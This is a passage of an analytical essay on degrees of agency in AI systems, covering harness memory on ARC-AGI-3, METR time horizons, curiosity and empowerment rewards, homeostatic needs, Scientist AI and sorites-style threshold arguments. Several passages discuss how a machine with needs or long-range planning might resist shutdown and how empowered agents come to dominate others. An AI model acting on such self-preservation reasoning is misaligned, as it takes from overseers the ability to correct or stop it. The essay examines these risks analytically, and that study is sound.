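OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record,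 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games. OpenAI has an interest in reporting better scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

A chess player who forgot her thoughts after each move, and had only the board, a list of moves and a few notes, would play worse even though she could still judge a position as well as before. The Standard harness seems to limit Astra in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so it may be more accurate to say that the Standard harness removes an ability than that the adapter adds one.

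The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent shows that what a single model achieves can depend greatly on what it can remember. It doesn't show that memory is enough, since Sol had the same two advantages in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3 per cent, although on a different set of games. Astra's 99.9 per cent isn't directly comparable with Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent either, because, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the two scores come from different harnesses. The article acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage was among the many reports that compared them. On the Standard harness alone, Astra still beats Sol by about 55 points, a difference that comes from the models.

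Other harnesses may have similar effects. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. The comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games.

It is also uncertain which component of agency a high score reflects. The games reach a model as grids of numbers, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the results depend on perception rather than planning. If so, a better harness might help a system see the game, not plan its moves. ARC Prize also notes that the games' rules never vary by chance and their goals are closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that Astra could run Luna's shop for a year, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

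Tools can improve a system's planning as well as its efficacy. In a harness called PRO-LONG, the model Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements, then checked those predictions against how the patrols actually moved. The human testers had no such tools, so the result reflects what the model and its tools can do together.

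### Training on longer tasks

A harness can store a plan, but the model still has to use it well. Developers can train it to do so by reinforcement learning on tasks that may take hundreds of steps. The same mechanism teaches a model to open a file before repairing a program, but in these longer tasks the reward comes much later. This should increase planning and goal-directedness, because the model learns to take steps that are useful only after many others.

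METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on long tasks with the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert.
2. An LLM agent attempts the tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

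A simple way to write such a curve is:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the agent succeeds at 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the agent itself may take much less.

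METR estimated a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The shorter estimates are also rough. In January, METR (2026) called its error ranges "still very wide" and reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others take. The measured speed of progress also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

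*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results METR published in November as evidence of fast progress that is getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal relies on a report in The Information for these claims.

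Agents do less well in ordinary work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded at 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. METR's figure of a week is so much longer than OpenAI's few hours because the two measure different things. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate how much real work an agent can do alone, because they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. Hong (2026) gives him some support in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

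One would expect this difference from how the models are trained. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review as reporting that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of them useful.

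A longer horizon could mean more agency or just more skill. A simple computer program can multiply two 200-digit numbers, which would take a person hours, but nobody would call it an agent. Suppose, too, that a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.5 per cent gives it an even chance of completing 138. Its horizon has doubled, though it plans no further ahead than before and still can't recover from a mistake.

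Real long tasks are rarely like this. An agent that works through a week-long project will almost certainly make errors, and it can finish only if it notices some of them, repairs them and returns to the original goal. This takes self-monitoring and persistence, which are parts of agency. A long horizon is therefore reasonable evidence of more agency when the task lets the agent recover from errors, but poor evidence when the task mostly requires accuracy. Researchers could test recovery separately from accuracy by breaking something halfway through a task and seeing whether the agent fixes it. They could also apply Everitt and colleagues' ratio, which compares a model's results with what its abilities allow, to tasks of increasing length. If the ratio stayed the same while the horizon grew, the model would have gained skill without becoming more inclined to use it.

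### Curiosity and goals of one's own

Even an agent that works on a task for a week has usually received the task from someone else, whereas children at play set their own goals. Sigaud, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autonomous Agents*, want machines to do the same, and use the word *autotelic* for agents that set their own goals and learn to reach them. This mainly increases autonomy, because the designer no longer chooses each goal, although she still chooses the process that generates goals.

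One such process is curiosity. Rewarding a system for finding anything new doesn't work well, because a screen of random static is always new and the system could watch it for ever. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, adopts Jürgen Schmidhuber's solution, which is to reward progress in learning:

> reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose a robot pushes a ball around a room. At first its predictions of where the ball will go have an error of 5. After some practice, its error on the same observations is 3, so it gets a reward of 2. It gets no reward for watching static, because practice doesn't improve its predictions, or for watching a ball that never moves, because there is nothing left to learn. The robot should therefore spend its time on things it can only just learn to predict, and move on as they become familiar.

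Csaky expects that a system that learns to predict more will usually gain control too, but not always. For example, an astronomer can predict an eclipse but cannot change it. His paper is a research programme, with a list of findings that would count against each hypothesis.

*Empowerment* rewards control more directly. It is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into what it later observes:

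> E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O | s)

- s is the situation the system is in now.
- A is a sequence of actions and O is the observation that follows it.
- I is the *mutual information* between them, which is how much you would learn about one by finding out the other.
- p(a) is how often the system chooses each sequence. The maximum is over all the ways it could choose.

If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the system can bring about. For example, a robot in the middle of an empty grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. It can end up in five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the robot can end up in only three cells and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

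The corner also shows why the formula needs a maximum. Three of the robot's five actions leave it where it is. If it picked actions at random, it would stay put 60 per cent of the time, and the result would carry only 1.37 bits of information about its action. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it has to produce each of the three results equally often.

Unreliable actions lower empowerment. The mouse on the icy squares ends up on the side it chooses 75 per cent of the time, so its choice between left and right gives it only 0.19 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit on dry ground. If the ice sends it the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, its empowerment is still 0.19 bits, because a mouse that knows about the ice can head for the side it doesn't want. If the ice sends it the wrong way 50 per cent of the time, its empowerment is zero.

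In a large environment, nobody can list every result of a system's actions. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes how to get around this by training a second program to guess the system's last action from what changed. The easier the action is to guess, the more the system's choice made a difference, and the higher its reward.

A robot that seeks empowerment tries to keep its options open, so it will leave the corner of a grid for the middle, but it may then stay there. Belikov points out that a system can score well by switching among the many states within reach in a small area, without exploring further, because empowerment rewards it for having options whether or not it uses them. Curiosity could make up for this, since a robot that has learned all about one room would have to leave to learn more. Belikov also suggests environments in which food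 or energy runs out, so that the robot has to keep moving to new places.

He compares such systems with bumblebees, which roll small balls without any reward, apparently in play. The comparison sets a useful standard, but he proposes it as something to test and does not claim that current systems meet it.

### Empowerment with more than one agent

One system's control can reduce another's. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated agents that had no task. Each agent treated the effects of the others' actions as noise that interfered with its own control. A program adjusted the agents' strategies in turn until no agent could gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each agent then moved in whichever direction raised its own empowerment.

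In the first experiment, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, and the cord held the other one down. If the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each then usually had less empowerment than a strong pendulum paired with a much weaker one.

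Shah and colleagues next made the right-hand pendulum act to increase the empowerment of the left-hand one. The left-hand pendulum could then stand up with a much weaker motor, including in cases where it could not have stood up on its own.

The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. When they followed only this tendency, they all ended up flying in the same direction, and each lost most of its control over its own course. When each agent sought empowerment, the flock split into two streams going opposite ways. In another run, with 100 agents, one was the leader and all the others acted to empower it. The others flew together in one direction, and the leader flew in the opposite direction.

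Nobody programmed the domination or the two streams, so they are good evidence that a very general drive can produce organised behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the agents had goals of their own, because a designer who doesn't choose the goals still has to choose what counts as control. In both experiments, Shah and colleagues chose an angle as the thing each agent sought to control, and they expect that a different choice would produce different behaviour.

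### Needs and bodies

Failing to stand up does the pendulums no harm. Some researchers want to give machines needs, partly so that machines have a stake in their own actions, which they lack according to the organisational view of agency.

The usual method is a *homeostatic reward*, which a system earns by bringing some internal quantity closer to a target. In a simple version:

> reward = distance from target before acting − distance from target after acting

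Suppose a robot's target charge is 80, and its reward is the reduction in its distance from that target. If its charge is 40, a visit to the charger that adds 20 reduces the distance from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If its charge is 75, the same visit takes it to 95 and increases the distance from 5 to 15, so the reward is −10. The value of charging depends on the robot's condition, much as the value of a pellet depends on whether a rat has just eaten. This is something like built-in devaluation, but only a robot that consults the current value when it chooses would stop going to the charger as soon as charging lost its value.

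Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think that needs could do much more than this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A physical agent is *vulnerable*, because the world can damage its sensors, its limbs and the mechanism that chooses its actions.
2. It is also *mortal*. Without effort it will drift into a state from which it can never act again, and in that state its empowerment is zero.
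3. To avoid this for a long time, it has to keep many options open, which requires a good understanding of itself and its surroundings.
4. Its surroundings include other agents, and in the long run their help can open up more options than it could find alone.
5. So it will have reason to protect their ability to act, and may come to treat them as part of what it is maintaining.

The early steps have some support. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulated agents that avoid death without any reward for survival, because death would end the variety of things they can do. These agents go straight to food when their energy is low and behave more freely when it is not. This seems to be a real gain in goal-directedness, since the agents pursue a goal across changing conditions without being assigned it each time.

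The step to caring about others has much weaker support. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a study in which two agents each had to look after themselves to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition did not help. It helped only when its drive included the partner's needs as well as its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this to support their idea that care comes from extending the boundary of the self. But the experimenters extended that boundary, and the agents' vulnerability did not. The result could equally suggest that designers who want a machine to care have to build the care in.

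The linked pendulums raise the same doubt, because the stronger one held the weaker one down. (Daniel Polani is a co-author of both papers.) Christov-Moore and colleagues can reply that domination benefits an agent only in the short term, and the pendulums' controllers planned just 1.3 seconds ahead. This is fair, but people who could plan decades ahead have often dominated those who depended on them. Mutual dependence gives an agent a reason to help only while it needs the other party, and a powerful machine might not need people for long.

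Such a machine might also resist being switched off, as Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that a powerful system with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be easier to correct because it shares some of our priorities. But sharing a priority can also cause conflict. If a care robot with a nearly empty battery finds a patient on the floor, its need for power competes with the patient's need for help. An ordinary robot would also need a rule about its battery, but running out of power would not matter to it.

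### Building in the order of evolution

In his 2025 article, Tomasello advises researchers who want more human-like AI to study how biological agents evolved. Researchers could follow this advice most literally by building his four forms of agency in the order they evolved, from a lizard's pursuit of goals to goals shared through language.

Language models developed in almost the reverse order. They could discuss plans and promises before they had any means of carrying them out, and engineers added goals, tools and memory later. This may help explain failures like that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did not follow its own advice about measuring blocks. In Tomasello's scheme, the later levels exist to regulate the earlier ones, so a system that learned to talk about control before it had much to control might well have a weak connection between what it says and what it does.

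One objection is that engineers need not repeat history. Csaky makes a similar point about efficiency by comparing AI with flight, where progress came from solving the problem rather than copying the anatomy of birds. Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that a system can become a capable planner without a lizard stage. The order may still matter for reliability. Belikov proposes an agent that first learns to move by exploring and only then learns to pursue goals. Researchers could test whether the order makes any difference by comparing this agent with one that learned both at once or in the opposite order.

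### Keeping some components low

More agency is not always better. In a 2025 paper on the risks of superintelligent agents, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world without trying to change it. One part would propose theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer to avoid overconfidence. The system would have no goals beyond giving accurate answers, so it should have no reason to deceive anyone or gather power.

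Such a system could still be very useful. It could help scientists choose experiments. It could also help guard against harmful actions by other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. Software could then block the action if the probability was too high. The system's agency profile would combine great knowledge with as little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy as possible.

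The main difficulty is that a harness can supply the goal that the designers left out. Suppose someone writes a program that asks the system which message would most probably persuade a customer to buy, sends that message, reports the customer's answer and asks again. The predictor still has no goal, but together with the program it pursues sales. Bengio and his co-authors could answer that the model did not acquire this goal by accident, because the person who wrote the program supplied it. This is an advantage, since somebody chose the goal and can inspect it. But the system remains safe only if its owners also control what other people connect it to.

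They would also have to resist a strong temptation to connect it to things themselves. A system that only gives advice leaves people to do the work, and many will pay to avoid that. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. When a separate question asked about staff, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team. OpenAI sells agents, so its employees are hardly typical, but their answers suggest how hard it would be for a business to do without agents while its rivals used them.

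Some components of agency make an artificial system more useful than others do. Sigaud and colleagues note that an agent that decided everything for itself, without regard to anyone's wishes, would probably be useless. They therefore want agents that set their own goals but remain open to teaching. They take as their model a study in which a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid, and part of her job was to keep drawing the children back from goals of their own. Most businesses would rather not have to redirect a system in this way. They want one that plans well, persists and can act on the world, in pursuit of goals that somebody else has set.

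This suggests that designers could leave out self-chosen goals and a need to survive without losing much, at least in commercial systems. A delivery company, for example, gains nothing from giving its van-scheduling program a need to keep running. But a program without that need could still resist a shutdown if it plans far enough ahead, because being shut down would prevent it from scheduling vans.

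## Whether a gradual increase crosses a threshold

Engineers might give a van-scheduling program more memory one month, a new tool the next and longer training after that. If the program eventually becomes an agent, it seems odd to suppose that one of these updates made it one. The gradualist argument puts this thought in general terms:

1. Each component of agency comes in degrees.
2. Engineers can raise each component by small changes.
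3. No small change turns a non-agent into an agent.
4. So engineers can increase agency without crossing a sharp threshold.

### The heap paradox

Premise 3 has the same form as the *sorites* paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, neither do two, and if two don't, neither do three. By the same reasoning, a million grains don't make a heap.

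Suppose a row of 1,000 machines runs from a pocket calculator to a robot as flexible as a rat, and each machine differs only slightly from its neighbours. The calculator is not an agent. If no small change turns a non-agent into an agent, the second machine isn't an agent either, nor is the third, and so on up to the robot. Premise 3 therefore implies that no machine can become an agent gradually, which is the opposite of what gradualists wanted it to show.

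Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this kind of reasoning. Defenders of the *epistemic theory* hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On this view, one machine in the row is the first agent, and premise 3 is false. Timothy Williamson thinks that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody could know all the facts about its use or how those facts fix the boundary. Even defenders of the theory admit it is hard to believe.

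*Supervaluationists* think that people have never settled exactly what a vague word means. One acceptable precise definition of "agent" might put the line at machine 400, and another at machine 600. On their view, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable definition. It is therefore true that some machine is the first agent, so premise 3 is false, but it is not true of any particular machine that it is the first agent. Critics find that combination hard to accept.

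According to *degree theories*, truth comes in degrees. Suppose that in a series of machines, "this machine is an agent" becomes truer by a thousandth with each machine. In a common version of the theory, "if machine 500 is not an agent, neither is machine 501" is then 99.9 per cent true. Each step loses very little truth, but a long chain of such steps can lead from a truth to a falsehood. One difficulty for these theories is that some cases may be impossible to rank. We may be unable to say which of two patches is redder if they differ in both hue and brightness, and the same problem arises when we compare agency profiles.

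*Contextualists* think the boundary moves as we consider different cases. Suppose someone walks along the row and has to classify each machine. At some point she switches from "not an agent" to "agent". On Diana Raffman's account, she would then reclassify the last few machines she passed as agents too. So she never draws a line between two neighbours while comparing them, which helps explain why premise 3 seems true.

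None of these theories makes premise 3 completely true. But only the epistemic theory puts a sharp boundary in the row, and even that boundary depends on how people use a word, so the machines on either side may be almost identical. Gradualists can therefore replace premise 3 with the more modest claim that no small change makes a large difference to how a machine works. This claim does not lead to the paradox, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

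Another article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes uncertainty due to a concept from uncertainty due to our limited tests, and our doubts about machines include both kinds. We may not know whether an LLM agent's written reasons affect its choices, but we could find out by experiment. If we knew exactly how the system worked and still couldn't decide whether to call it an agent, our uncertainty would come from the vagueness of the word "agent".

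### Degrees and thresholds together

Heating water at sea level from 99 to 100 °C is as small a change as heating it from 98 to 99 °C, but it brings the water to a boil. A glass can be more or less full, and it can also be completely full. So premises 1 and 2 could both be true even if agency had a threshold.

Dung accepts that agency has both degrees and a threshold, because he thinks a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent at all, much as a glass with no water is empty. He also thinks there are probably borderline cases of agency. On his test, a system has a goal if attributing one helps us predict its behaviour. Since this may help only a little, we should expect borderline cases.

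Boiling is a different kind of threshold, because the water starts to behave in a new way. If agency has this kind of threshold, the modest claim is false, and some small change has a large effect on how a system works.

### Partial self-maintenance

Requiring an agent to maintain itself may not set a clear threshold, because a chemical system could maintain itself in part. The line between a bacterium, which makes its own parts, and a thermostat, which makes none, seems clear. A droplet would be harder to place if its reactions produced its membrane but a chemist had to supply one of its catalysts. It would do more to maintain itself than a candle flame and less than a bacterium.

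Defenders of the self-maintenance view could answer that a system either keeps itself going or runs down. Suppose the droplet loses 10 per cent of its membrane every hour and makes enough to replace 9 per cent. After 100 hours, it would have about 37 per cent of its membrane left. If it replaced the full 10 per cent, it would last as long as its supplies did. This is a real threshold, and a slight improvement in one reaction could take the droplet across it.

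I doubt it is a threshold in agency, though, because the two droplets do the same things at nearly the same rate. A dying animal can still act, even though it too may be losing tissue faster than it can replace it.

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) propose a spectrum of agency based on the constraints that a system generates for itself. They look for a loop in which a system compresses many small events into a few overall quantities, which then limit what its parts do. In a bacterium, the signal that controls the motors is one of these quantities. Such loops can let a system respond to events in advance. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually comes before a shortage of oxygen. When experimenters reversed this pattern, the bacteria evolved a weaker link between temperature and respiration.

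Horibe and Suzuki count a system as an agent only if it has the loop and its organisation does not come from an outside designer. Their verdicts include these:

| System | Compresses details into overall quantities | These constrain its parts | Generates its own constraints | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical governor that regulates a steam engine's speed | No | Yes | Does not apply | No |
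| Language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimally |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximally |

This spectrum begins with the bacterium, which is already an agent, so it does not show that a non-agent can become an agent gradually. But gradualists could extend it downwards. A language model fails to qualify as an agent because its designers trained it to meet an outside standard, but a system could get some of its limits from designers and generate others itself. The desert robot that kept a larger power reserve after a bad sandstorm had set one of its own limits, although engineers had set the rest. Horibe and Suzuki suggest building artificial agents by replacing outside objectives with limits that the system generates to keep itself going, and engineers could presumably do this one objective at a time.

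### New architectures

Tomasello holds that agency evolved through qualitatively distinct architectures, and his *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) distinguishes types of agent by how they regulate themselves. A squirrel has a level of control that a lizard lacks, and it is hard to imagine an animal having only part of that level.

Two architectures can be very different and still have a series of small steps between them. Over a period of weeks, a tadpole that breathes with gills becomes a frog that breathes with lungs. *Agency and Cognitive Development* (Tomasello, 2024) describes a similar process in children. Tomasello argues that their cognitive architecture has to mature, because if learning alone explained how their thinking changes, they could learn anything at any age. Infants pursue goals from birth and gain further capacities as they grow, and each new level of control presumably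 develops gradually.

A new level could start small in a machine too. Suppose engineers connect an LLM agent to a second program that can reject its plans. At first the program reviews one plan in a hundred, later one in ten, and eventually all of them. Connecting the program is a definite event, but the agent behaves almost as it did the day before. If the engineers instead had the program review every plan from the start, the change would be sudden, but only because they had skipped the intermediate versions.

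Tomasello counts lizards as agents, and his stages distinguish kinds of agent. Even a sharp boundary between two stages would therefore not separate agents from non-agents.

### A threshold for language models

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give the most direct defence of a threshold in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They argue that a system with some agent-like qualities still differs in kind from an agent. They were replying to the philosophers Symons and Abumusab, who think it more useful to study dimensions and degrees of agency than to ask what qualifies as an agent.

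In their model, an agent is a system that things can be up to. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on three factors:

- *Accessible history*: what this individual has learned and done.
- *Adaptive repertoire*: the ways it can act, which it can add to or use differently.
- *Environment*: everything outside it.

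The agent's actions change these factors, and the changes affect what it does next. An agent must also develop goals beyond those that evolution or a designer gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open whatever it finds. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think single-celled organisms do not qualify, because their reactions depend on their species and not on what they have learned as individuals.

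The language models of 2024 fell short in different ways. Coscientist, a system that planned and ran chemistry experiments, could search the web, read documents, run code and operate laboratory equipment. It could not add to these four tools, and it started from scratch after each experiment.

The characters in the simulated town had the history that Coscientist lacked. Each one looked up relevant memories before acting and drew general conclusions from them, for example that it liked music. After a prompt led one character to organise a Valentine's party, some of the others changed their plans for the day to attend. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters could count as genuine agents within the simulation, though their creators made no such claim.

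Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining the two designs by giving a system like Coscientist a lasting memory and the ability to adapt its tools or write new ones. They thought we should at least consider such a system a potential agent.

Agents in 2026 have some of these additions. Luna, the agent that managed a shop, had a memory that lasted for months, although it lost track of its own attendance policy. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to help it through a maze game. It is less clear whether these agents develop new goals. Luna adopted its attendance policy while running the shop, somewhat as the monkey's new goal grew out of looking for food. If a goal adopted this way counts as new, an agent with both Luna's memory and Astra's ability to write tools would probably meet the conditions. It may not meet them if a new goal has to be more than a means to an old one.

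Even so, the threshold would not be sharp. A memory can last for an hour, a week or a year, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not specify how long it must last. They also draw their line in a very different place from Horibe and Suzuki, who count bacteria as agents and language models as non-agents. One pair could be wrong, but if there were an obvious natural boundary between agents and everything else, we would expect researchers to agree about bacteria.

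### Jumps in performance

A machine can suddenly start succeeding at a task without gaining any new component of agency. Suppose again that a single mistake ruins a task, this time one with 100 steps. If the chance of getting each step right is p, whatever happened before, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰⁰:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% |
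| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Someone who looked only at completed tasks might think the machine had acquired a new ability as its accuracy per step rose from 95 to 99 per cent, but counting correct steps would show steady improvement. Conversely, giving a lasting memory to an agent that does only one-minute tasks might bring it closer to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold without improving its results.

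Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives multi-step reasoning as an example. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), Wei's catalogue contains 137 abilities.

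In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden gain, for the same reason as in the table. When Schaeffer and colleagues used continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

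Later work gave each side some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their *loss*, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, performance rose only once the loss fell below a certain level. This was still true with a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer.

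Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that could not. The proportion of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily get a failure at one size and a success at the next, which would look like a sudden jump.

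The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring alone did not explain the difference between them. Models also had to be a minimum size to handle the longer numbers. Those with a single layer never learned to, and successful ones appeared abruptly at three layers.

Thresholds in ability can therefore be real, but being able to add longer numbers does not make a model more of an agent. Berti and colleagues think an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They follow David Krakauer and colleagues in looking for a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the new behaviour. They note that nobody has yet applied this test to most of Wei's 137 abilities.

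A similar test would make sense for agency. To show that a small change had turned a system into an agent, researchers would need to find that the change brought a new form of control, not just a higher score. For example, the system might begin to compare the outcomes of its options and use such comparisons in many unrelated tasks.

### Drawing a line anyway

Courts and regulators sometimes have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a company needs a licence to run a system. Many countries similarly let people vote from age 18, although people become competent adults gradually. The exact age is partly arbitrary, but some ages, such as 4 or 60, would be bad choices.

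Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a threshold partly for practical reasons of this kind. They point out that we rely on machines without trusting them, so we check their output and keep fail-safes in place. If a system were an agent like us, we might give it responsibilities that we now give only to people, and it might no longer be right to treat it merely as a tool. Somebody has to decide when to make such changes, which is a good reason to set a threshold but does not show that one already exists in nature.

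The best place to draw a line depends on its purpose and on how much harm mistakes would do. A safety regulator can reasonably include many borderline cases, because inspecting a harmless program may waste a day, while failing to inspect a dangerous one could lead to serious damage. The regulator also has to expect companies to stay just below any exact limit. If the law required supervision for agents that kept their memories for 30 days, a company could delete the memories on the 29th day. A rule based on several components together, with room for inspectors to use judgement in close cases, would be harder to avoid.
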